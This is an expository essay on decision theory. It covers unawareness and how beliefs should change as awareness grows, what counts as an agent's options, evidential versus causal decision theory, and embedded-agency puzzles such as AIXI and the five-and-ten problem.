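### Looking before leaping

Savage contrasted two proverbs. Someone who follows "look before you leap" works out everything that might happen, decides what she would do in each case, and then chooses a complete plan. Someone who follows "cross that bridge when you come to it" leaves some decisions until later. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls an agent's world small if she can always look before she leaps, and large if there are some decisions she can't make in advance. Savage thought his theory was valid only for small worlds, so applying it requires replacing the full decision with a simplified table.

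In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give an example based on events in 1920s Australia. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep paying people to uproot it by hand. The chances and utilities in this version of her table are illustrative.

| Option | Moth eats the cactus (60%) | Moth doesn't eat it (40%) |
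|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | cactus eradicated (10) | cactus thriving, money wasted (2) |
| Keep uprooting | cactus thriving (4) | cactus thriving (4) |

Releasing the moth scores 6.8 and uprooting scores 4. Suppose she now adds the possibility of a drought. The table grows to four states, but a drought doesn't change any of the consequences, because she cares only about weeds and pests. If she still thinks there is a 60% chance overall that the moth will eat the cactus, both scores stay the same.

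Suppose instead she adds the possibility that the moth will become a pest and eat native plants. This has a 25% chance, whether or not the moth eats the cactus, and lowers the score by 12 points if it happens. Releasing the moth then scores only 6.8 − 3 = 3.8, so she should keep uprooting.

The small table could have given this answer too, if its utilities had allowed for the pest. "Cactus eradicated" is worth 10 without a pest and −2 with one, which averages 7. A failed release averages −1 in the same way, so the expected utility of releasing is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−1) = 3.8. In general, a small table agrees with a larger one if the probabilities match and each rough consequence has the average utility of the detailed consequences it covers. But she needs the larger table, or a good guess about it, to find those averages.

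Jeffrey's theory builds this averaging into the value of every description. If *p* is a description and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the different ways it could be true, its desirability is

*D*(*p*) = Σ *D*(*p*ᵢ) · *P*(*p*ᵢ given *p*).

An agent can therefore describe her options roughly or in detail and get the same answer. But she can only average over possibilities she has thought of.

### Lemonade in hot weather

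Savage's theory requires consequences to be described more precisely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend, and she prefers lemonade in hot weather and cocoa in cold weather. "I drink lemonade" is then too vague to be a consequence under Savage's axiom P3 (state neutrality), because its place in her ranking depends on the weather. She has to use "I drink lemonade in hot weather" and "I drink lemonade in cold weather" instead.

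With two kinds of weather and four consequences (each drink in each kind of weather), she has 16 acts to rank, because Savage's theorem covers every assignment of consequences to states. Only four make sense: lemonade whatever the weather, cocoa whatever the weather, and two plans that depend on the weather. Each of the other 12 gives her something impossible in at least one state, such as lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. These 12 include all four constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state.

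The theory can't leave these acts out, because Savage uses constant acts to define how an agent ranks consequences, and his bets need a prize that she could win in any state. Nobody can offer "lemonade in hot weather" as a prize for correctly betting on cold weather. More detailed consequences make state neutrality more plausible but add more impossible acts. Including regret in the consequences, to make sense of the Allais choices, also adds impossible acts. The agent then has to rank acts that give her "nothing, after refusing a certain $2,400" when nobody offered her a certain prize.

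The philosopher James Dreier has argued that this problem isn't very important, and people can perhaps form preferences about things that can't happen. But they can't act on those preferences, which is awkward for anyone who thinks preferences are patterns in choices.

Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem, because the agent ranks only what she considers possible. But we can infer less about her beliefs, because the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two events is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices see this as a serious fault. James Joyce thinks this result is correct, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine someone's beliefs.

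### What the agent hasn't noticed

On Steele and Stefánsson's definition, an agent is aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering evidence or thinking further. She can therefore be unaware of something familiar that she has forgotten, as well as something for which she lacks the scientific concept. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative, and nobody making the decision considered the climate. The decision-makers arguably made the right choice, but they were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

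Being unaware of something is different from giving it a probability of zero. A conservationist who is certain that the moth won't become a pest would bet against it at any odds. One who has never thought of the possibility has no opinion on such a bet, and offering it to her makes her aware of the possibility. This makes unawareness hard to study through choices.

An agent who suspects that her list of consequences is incomplete can try to allow for the gap before she chooses. If she doesn't suspect it, she can't take the gap into account, and the only question is how she should change her beliefs if she discovers it.

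### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose a cook thinks there is an 80% chance that an egg is good and a 20% chance that it is rotten. She then realizes that someone may have hard-boiled it, and gives this a 10% chance. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old probabilities should shrink but stay in the same ratio. The chance of a good egg becomes 72% and the chance of a rotten one 18%, so good is still four times as likely as rotten. In general, if the new possibility gets probability *q*, she multiplies each old probability by 1 − *q*. If she later finds out that the egg isn't hard-boiled, ordinary updating takes her back to 80% and 20%.

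The rule doesn't determine the 10%, but it limits how much the discovery can change her decision. With the utilities from the omelette table and a 20% chance of a rotten egg, the bowl had an expected utility of 8 and the saucer 8.6. The old states now have only 90% of the probability, so the saucer's lead from them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.54. The bowl is now the better choice only if its utility is more than 5.4 points higher than the saucer's when the egg is hard-boiled.

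Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. The main idea is that growing awareness doesn't change how an agent ranks acts when she considers only the old states. In their model, a state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states, and adding a third consequence makes nine. They also cover the discovery of new acts, and of new links between acts and consequences, as when an agent learns that an act could have a consequence she had ruled out.

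Richard Bradley defends a more general version. In his example, someone considers whether tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and whether it will be hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If she realises that it might also be humid or not, each of the eight splits in two, which philosophers call refinement. Bradley thinks the probabilities of the original eight should then stay the same, because learning that her categories were too coarse gives her no reason to change them. If she realises instead that it might be misty, which she takes to exclude the other four kinds of weather, she adds two possibilities to the eight. This is called expansion, and Bradley would keep the ratios between the original eight probabilities the same.

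### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule fails when a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one example, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that his partner and his best friend are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he hadn't thought of. It now seems reasonable for him to think an affair less likely than before, relative to their just being friends.

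Suppose he first thought there was an 80% chance of an affair and a 20% chance that they were just friends, and he now thinks there is a 50% chance of the party. Karni and Vierø's rule lowers the chance of an affair to 40% and the chance of a friendly visit for some other reason to 10%, which keeps the ratio between them at four to one. But the total chance that they are just friends, including the party, rises to 60%. The rule can therefore hold for the detailed possibilities he started with but fail for the broader claim that they are just friends. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be right in models like Karni and Vierø's, where each new state excludes all the old ones.

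Their example of refinement is harder to handle in this way. Someone is going to the cinema without knowing whether the film will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the film, which will be in French or German, might use easy or difficult language. She expects easy language because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. If she initially gave a thriller a 50% chance, but now gives easy language an 80% chance and thinks that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, her chance of a thriller should rise to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, whereas Bradley's rule would keep it at 50%.

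A defender of the rule could say that the change happens in two steps. The agent first thinks of the language without changing her other beliefs, and then draws a conclusion from it. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be an odd, spontaneous kind of learning. But it doesn't seem so odd, because people often change their minds by noticing how things they already believed fit together.

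Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raises a deeper problem with two examples. In the first, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears singing in the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone about to toss a fair ten-pence coin thinks that the tails side always shows a lion, then realises that it might show Stonehenge. The table gives the natural response in each case, with illustrative figures for the new possibilities.

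| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singing in the shower | landlord 50%, Bob 50% | landlord 40%, Bob 40%, other tenant 20% |
| Coin toss | heads 50%, lion 50% | heads 50%, lion 40%, Stonehenge 10% |

The guest still thinks the landlord and Bob are equally likely to be the singer, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%. The person with the coin still thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so heads becomes more likely than a lion. Yet the two examples have the same structure, since both start with two equally likely possibilities and add a new one from the same broader category as one of them (tenants or tails). Mahtani concludes that no formal rule using only the earlier probabilities can be right in both cases.

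Mahtani thinks the difference comes from attitudes that people already have towards things they haven't consciously considered. A first-time guest in what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant. Someone who is close friends with Bob and the landlord, and has often stayed in their small flat, would be astonished. Mahtani argues that the two guests' attitudes must have differed beforehand, even though neither had thought about another tenant. Perhaps they even had different probabilities for it all along, in which case they were never unaware in the sense that interests decision theorists.

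But the coin doesn't require this explanation. The person tossing it already believes that heads and tails are equally likely whatever the pictures look like. This belief isn't about Stonehenge, and the two starting probabilities of 50% don't include it. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to Mahtani that the agent first revises her set of possibilities and only then extends her beliefs to the new set. One could then treat Stonehenge as splitting tails and the other tenant as adding a person to the list of possible singers. Once the agent has made that distinction, a rule for probabilities can give different answers in the two cases, but she needs to know something about coins and flats to make it.

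### A column for everything else

An agent who suspects she has missed a possibility can add a state that means "something I haven't thought of". The philosopher Abner Shimony called this a catch-all in 1970. Bradley asks how anyone could choose a probability for it when she knows nothing about what it contains. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the idea is clear, because understanding "everything else" seems to require a grasp of the complete set of possibilities, of which the agent's list is only a part. They allow that people can have beliefs about vague possibilities, but deny that rationality requires everyone to include a catch-all.

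de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard probability theory already requires one. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. If she has a probability for "a novel or poems", she must also have one for "neither", and that is a catch-all. It could be zero only if she were certain that the book is one or the other. Ordinary updating would then keep it at zero whatever she learned, short of something she had also considered impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes de Canson to hold that an agent should always give some positive probability to states or outcomes she is unaware of.

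De Canson also answers Bradley's question: an agent can have evidence about how likely the catch-all is without knowing what it contains. If the friend who gave her the book loves experimental literature, it may be quite likely that the book is neither a novel nor poetry. She may find it harder to compare the two possibilities she does understand, if she and her friend have never discussed novels or poetry. Similarly, scientists who know how many past theories have failed have a reason to expect that the right one is still missing from their list.

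On this account, someone who discovers short stories just splits her catch-all. If she gave novels 50%, poems 20% and "neither" 30%, she might now give stories 20% and anything else 10%. Her other probabilities don't have to change. The account doesn't cover someone who is convinced that novels and poems are the only possible kinds of book. De Canson regards this as part of an older problem, that the theory requires people to recognise every logical possibility.

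The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose that agents estimate the probability of a catch-all from past surprises. If the conservationist's agency has released 20 species, and three of them had effects that nobody had listed, she might give the catch-all a 15% chance. That estimate depends on which past cases she counts, since a moth may have little in common with a toad. The agency may also have missed some effects.

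### How bad is "something else"?

The conservationist needs a utility as well as a probability for "something I haven't thought of". This isn't a consequence in Savage's sense, because it doesn't describe what she ends up with, which could be wonderful or terrible. It is more like one of Jeffrey's rough descriptions, whose value is an average over the ways it could come true, but she can't list those ways.

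In her original table, made before she thought of the pest, releasing the moth scores 6.8. If only releasing the moth can bring a surprise, and the chance of one is 15%, releasing it scores 0.85 × 6.8 = 5.78, plus 0.15 times the average utility of a surprise. Uprooting still scores 4, so she should release the moth unless that average is below about −11.9.

She could assume that a surprise will be about as good as the consequences she has listed. The release then scores 6.8 again, and the catch-all makes no difference. She could assume the worst, but there is no limit to how bad an unknown consequence could be, so she would reject any act that might have one, including uprooting by hand. Or she could look at how the agency's three earlier surprises turned out. This seems the most sensible, though three cases are very few and people probably notice harmful surprises more than harmless ones.

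Karni and Vierø later showed that if an agent expects her awareness to grow and her preferences are consistent in certain ways, an observer can work out how good or bad she expects an unknown consequence to be. Their result doesn't help the agent decide how good or bad to expect it to be.

Steele and Stefánsson think that reasoning about a suspected gap in one's list of states may differ only in degree from other reasoning, since people have an imperfect grasp even of the states they do list. For example, "cactus eradicated" covers many outcomes the conservationist hasn't imagined. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, her guess about the catch-all is a rougher version of the guesses she has already made.

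An agent may also be able to put off the decision. The economist Evan Piermont uses this to test whether she suspects that she hasn't thought of everything. Suppose she can choose any plan she can think of, including plans such as "if the moth eats native plants, poison it". If she believes she has thought of everything, she gains nothing by waiting, because she can already choose a plan that covers every case. If she pays to postpone her choice anyway, she must expect to think of something new.

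For the conservationist, a trial in an enclosure could be worth the delay. Suppose it lowers her score by half a point and would reveal any surprise in time to cancel the release, but not whether the moth eats the cactus. If she cancels whenever there is a surprise, her score is 5.78 + 0.15 × 4 − 0.5 = 5.88. This is better than releasing the moth at once if surprises would score below about 0.7 on average. She then has to judge only whether surprises would usually be worse than a failed release, not whether they would be catastrophic. But a trial can reveal only what shows up while it lasts. Iceland's decision in 1904 came nearly seventy years before the danger of greenhouse gases became widely known.

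## What counts as an action, and can an agent reason about its own choice?

The conservationist can hold a trial only if a trial is among her options. Decision theory doesn't supply her list of options, just as it didn't supply the cook's three acts. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that philosophers have written little about what makes something an option.

The expected utility formula can't determine which actions are available to an agent. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that the formula gives a score to any statement. The statement that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago scores very high, but nobody can now choose to make it true.

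### The professor who puts things off

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The professor could agree and write the review, but if he agrees, he will put it off and never write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by the philosopher Holly Smith. The table adds illustrative values.

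| What the professor does | What happens to the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the review | first-rate job offer | 10 |
| Declines | second-rate job offer | 6 |
| Agrees and doesn't write it | no job offer | 0 |

If his options are the three rows of the table, he should agree and write the review. If his options are only to agree or to decline, he should decline, because if he agrees, the review won't get written. Philosophers called possibilists say he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts he could perform. Actualists say he should decline, because of what he would do after agreeing.

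Savage's method turns a series of decisions into a single choice of plan. This favours the possibilists, because "agree, then write the review" is one of the plans the professor can choose. But he can't carry out the whole plan today. He can only answer the student now and decide next month whether to write the review.

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism and accepted that the professor ought to decline and also ought to agree and write the review. He can't do both, but they argued that he can still do everything he ought to, because his duty to decline depends on the fact that he wouldn't write the review after agreeing. If he did agree and write it, he would have had no duty to decline.

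*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that this answer fails when the professor's future behaviour is a matter of chance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he will write the review if he agrees. Agreeing then has an expected value of 1, compared with 6 for declining, so he should decline. He should agree only if the chance is above 60%. Even if he agrees and does write the review, he ought to have declined, because the chance was only 10% when he agreed.

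### Options as decisions

Hedden sets three conditions on options: the agent must be able to take them, must believe that she can, and must have the same options as anyone else with the same beliefs and desires. To show why ability isn't enough, he imagines a hiker, Jane, at a fast, thigh-deep creek. She can get across, but she seriously doubts that she can.

Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back is worth 4, and trying to cross and falling in is worth −10. If the option is "ford the creek", it scores 10, because fording a creek means getting across it, and the probability of falling in, given that she gets across, is zero. The formula leaves out the danger she is worried about. If the option is "decide to ford the creek", and she thinks she has a 60% chance of success, it scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. That is less than 4, so she should turn back.

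Hedden also imagines that Jane has a twin with the same beliefs and desires who isn't strong enough to cross. If options depended on actual abilities, it might be irrational for Jane to turn back but irrational for her twin not to, although neither could tell which of the two she was. He concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now.

There are limits on what people can decide. In a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a mild toxin in an hour. You get the money for deciding, whether or not you drink. It seems you can't make the decision, because you know you will have no reason to drink when the time comes. On one prominent theory, which Hedden uses as an illustration, people can't make a decision that they believe they won't carry out. On that theory, the professor can't decide to agree and write the review,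 because he believes he won't write it, so he should decide to decline.

Hedden says we can still criticise him for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that he won't write the review.

On Hedden's view, the series of trades in a money pump can't be irrational, because no one can decide on and complete the whole series in a moment. The job candidate who pays $60 to get her original contract back has made three decisions, and we have to judge each one by what she wanted and believed at the time. Someone who thinks a rational person's choices should make sense over a lifetime will see this as an objection to Hedden's view.

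### The marksman and the robot

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) agrees that an option shouldn't include success, but argues that decisions, as we ordinarily describe them, have the same problem as acts. He borrows Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "He decides to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between them. A description of the exact forces in his joints would, but he wouldn't recognise it. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one particular set of forces, he wouldn't know how to win it, and that wouldn't make him irrational.

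Which decisions people can make may also depend on facts they don't know. Philosophers imagine a demon who watches someone's brain and strikes her down if she is about to decide to turn left. She can't decide to turn left, even though she has the same beliefs and desires as someone who can. Hedden answers that the demands of rationality don't apply to a person whom a demon is disrupting in this way.

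Schwarz's own proposal starts from a robot that usually moves left when its program selects a certain motor command, but may not if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. Schwarz gives each command a label, which works like a name and describes nothing. These labels are the options the robot compares, and it learns from experience what tends to follow each one. It might give itself an 80% chance of moving left if it chooses label X, and lower this to 50% when it learns that the floor is probably slippery.

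He suggests modelling people the same way. The marksman has a different label for each way of aiming and doesn't need to know what his joints are doing. Someone who chooses the label that normally raises her arm becomes certain of the label but can still doubt that her arm will go up.

The demon remains a difficulty even though Schwarz restricts the theory to agents who can make every decision they are considering. Someone who merely suspects that there is a demon seems to have a reason not to decide to turn left, but the formula leaves this reason out. The demon would strike before she decided, so given that she decides to turn left, the probability that it strikes her is zero. Jane's danger disappeared from the calculation in the same way when "ford the creek" was an option.

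Hedden's version is more useful for giving advice, because people can understand "decide to turn back" but not a label. Schwarz accepts that ordinary descriptions of acts do little harm in practice. For example, Savage's cook can list "break into bowl" as an option unless there is a serious chance that she will drop the egg on the floor.

### The smoker's lifespan

Whatever options are, the agent also needs to pair them with the right states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. She cares how long she lives, so she might define the states by her lifespan. The utilities here are illustrative.

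| Act | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Keep smoking | 11 | 3 |
| Quit | 10 | 2 |

The sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the agent's acts don't affect the probabilities of the states. Smoking is one point better in each column, but this doesn't show that she should smoke, because smoking makes a short life more likely and the two rows therefore need different probabilities.

Savage would therefore need states that describe how her body reacts to smoking. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will live long whether or not she quits, a 30% chance that she will live long only if she quits, and a 20% chance that she will die early either way.

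| Act | Long life either way (50%) | Long life only if she quits (30%) | Short life either way (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep smoking | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Quit | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Smoking now scores 7 and quitting scores 8.4. Smoking is no longer better in every column, because the middle column contains the cases where smoking would kill her.

The drawback is that to draw up this table, we must already know which states the agent thinks her acts can't affect. That is one of her beliefs, and Savage wanted to work out her beliefs from her preferences.

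### Acts as statements about the world

Jeffrey's theory works with the smoker's original table. It treats acts, states and consequences as propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. An act differs from other propositions only in that the agent can make it true if she chooses. Like any other proposition's, its desirability is the average desirability of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act.

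The figures above give the smoker a 50% chance of a long life if she smokes and an 80% chance if she quits. Smoking therefore scores 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 3 = 7, and quitting scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. These are the same scores as in Savage's larger table, but here the smoker didn't need to find states that are independent of her acts.

Since acts are propositions, she can also have beliefs about which one she will perform, much as she might have beliefs about what a friend will do. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she will quit, her prospects as a whole are worth 0.6 × 8.4 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.84.

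Conditional probabilities become controversial when an act is evidence for something that it doesn't cause. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Someone who may have it is deciding whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that petting is worth 1 point and having the parasite is worth −10, and that 30% of people who pet kittens have it, against 10% of those who don't. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the parasite given the act, so petting scores 1 − 3 = −2 and not petting scores −1. By this theory, she shouldn't pet the kitten. Causal decision theory uses the same probability for both acts, because petting a kitten can't give anyone the parasite, so petting scores one point higher. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) reports that decades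 of debate have produced no consensus on which theory is right.

### Betting on lunch

The smoker's 60% chance of quitting is a probability for an act she is still deciding whether to do. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn gave two arguments against using such probabilities in a decision.

One reason is that an agent's willingness to bet on her own choice doesn't show how likely she thought she was to make it. Suppose Ana is choosing between soup and salad, and someone offers her a bet that costs $1 and pays back $50 if she orders soup. She can take the bet, order soup and be $49 better off. If the bet cost $50 and paid back $99, the odds would be much worse, but she would still gain $49 by ordering soup, so she should be equally willing to take it. Her answer shows only whether $49 is enough to make her order soup. Savage's way of measuring belief works for eggs because the person betting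 can't choose whether the egg is good.

The other reason is that these probabilities make no difference to the choice. The smoker compares 7 with 8.4, and neither figure changes if her chance of quitting goes from 60% to 90%. Only the overall value of her prospects changes, which isn't one of the options she is comparing.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz took Levi and Spohn to hold that assigning probabilities to the acts one is deliberating about is incoherent. He examined both arguments and concluded that people can deliberate about an act while assigning it a probability. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi replied that he and Spohn claim only that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation, unless one adds further assumptions.

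James Joyce agrees that beliefs about one's own acts don't help justify those acts. But he thinks people can have such beliefs while deliberating, and that no plausible account of human agency can do without them. He also says Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. If beliefs are real mental states, Ana may be fairly sure that she will order soup even though no bet could measure how sure she is. Someone who defines belief by betting can't say this, so the dispute partly depends on whether one accepts mentalism.

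The argument from uselessness is stronger, but it applies only to the acts an agent is choosing between now. The professor has good reason to estimate the chance that he will write the review next month, because that chance determines whether he should agree today.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes a different claim, that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and her situation and even if she never chooses at random. An example from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows how this could happen. Someone resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells her she will do. The predictor must then either be wrong or hide the prediction from her. But if she is predicting her own action, she can't hide the prediction from herself.

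### Players inside the game

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who worked on the theory of AI, contrast two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. To him, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can look for the presses that give the best results. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

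AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. At each step it sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program three bits longer counts for an eighth as much. It drops any program that doesn't fit its observations so far. It then calculates the expected total reward from each action, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest total.

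AIXI can model any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so AIXI is not part of any world it considers. Savage's cook is in a similar position, since her decision table does not include how she decides.

Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, and no interface, such as a screen and controller, separates her from her surroundings. She can think about and change herself. Her next action is also a fact about her world, and since she will take only one action, it isn't obvious what it means to say that action is better than the alternatives.

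### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

If the agent uses Jeffrey's formula and already knows that it will take the $5, it can't calculate the value of taking the $10. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, which for taking the $10 is zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every action a nonzero probability.

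Another agent might use logic instead of probabilities. Suppose it knows its own program and the program that runs its world. The agent gets whichever bill it takes. It searches for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

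If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a logical system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

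1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent will find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
3. The world will pay $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent won't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever the part after "if" is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows both programs.
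6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and S is true. But the second half of S is true only because the agent never takes the $10. "If it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. To choose well, the agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the $10, and an "if" statement in this kind of logic doesn't contain that information. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent makes this mistake only when it has enough time to find the proof.

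An agent can make the same mistake without this program's rule of taking the $5 only when it finds a proof and the $10 by default, which may look rigged. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof about what each bill leads to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better bill. It gets the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if we make the world's program more complicated without changing what it pays, the correct proof gets longer, while the misleading one stays about the same length. The agent may then find the misleading proof first and take the $5.

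### Proposed repairs

Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the agent less sure of itself doesn't reliably solve the problem, even though no machine can be certain that its hardware will work. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still go wrong within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give an agent bad reasons for its choice. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning at the time, so it may always go left without learning anything about the right path.

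The agent could instead try each action occasionally and see what happens, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. An agent that takes the wrong bill one time in a hundred loses only five cents per choice on average and learns what both bills are worth. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

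But an act may have different results as a rare exception than as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant would steal only on rare occasions that even he couldn't predict, the interviewer might still hire him, so he could learn from exploration that stealing pays. If he stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see that and not hire him.

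A third approach is to define "what would happen" by changing the act from outside. In Sjölander's framework, a set of equations describes what causes what. To find out what would happen if an agent acted differently, we replace the equation that determines its act with the act we want to consider. With the two bills, we replace the agent's program with "takes the $10". The agent then gets $10, which is the right answer.

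This works if we know which part of the world to delete. Suppose two robots run the same program, and each can pay $1 to give the other $10. If we change only one robot's act, giving costs it $1 and brings it nothing, so it should keep its money. If we change both robots' acts, giving leaves each of them $9 better off. Demski and Garrabrant say that most of the work is marking off the agent from the rest of the world. We can do this easily for an agent we are studying, but the agent has to do it while being part of that world.

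Demski and Garrabrant left the problem open in 2019. In 2026, Sjölander complained that people often say one decision theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposed comparing theories by what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow each one. By that measure, and under certain assumptions, the best is his own new theory, in which agents maximise their estimate of the utility they personally would get from each act. The measure suits someone who designs agents or sets policy for them, but Emmy can't use it to find the boundary between herself and her world.

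### Does this happen to people?

People take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest asking yourself what would have to be true for you to take the $5. You might answer that you would have to be blind, which is absurd but harmless, because taking the $5 still looks worse. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant think that people avoid this in a way that nobody yet understands.

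People can't fall into this exact trap, because they can't prove theorems about their own brains. A machine that can read its own code can fall into it only if it also chooses by what it can prove about its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it shows that we don't have a good theory of what an agent means by "if I did that instead". They say they aren't worried that intelligent machines will really run into problems of this kind.

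People can fall into something like the trap of the left-hand path, though. Someone who never speaks in meetings may believe that he would speak only if he lost his temper, and that it would then go badly. He may be right about both, but he never learns how it would go if he spoke calmly, and his silence seems to confirm that he was right to keep quiet.

Professor Procrastinate may be in the same position. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of writing a review and declines every request, he never tests that figure. By his own estimate, he would lose 5 points by agreeing once, but that could be worthwhile if he expects many more requests and the true chance might be above 60%. The student whose job depends on the review may not want him to use it as a test. He would also have to be careful about what he concluded from writing one review, because he might write it only to find out whether he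 could.
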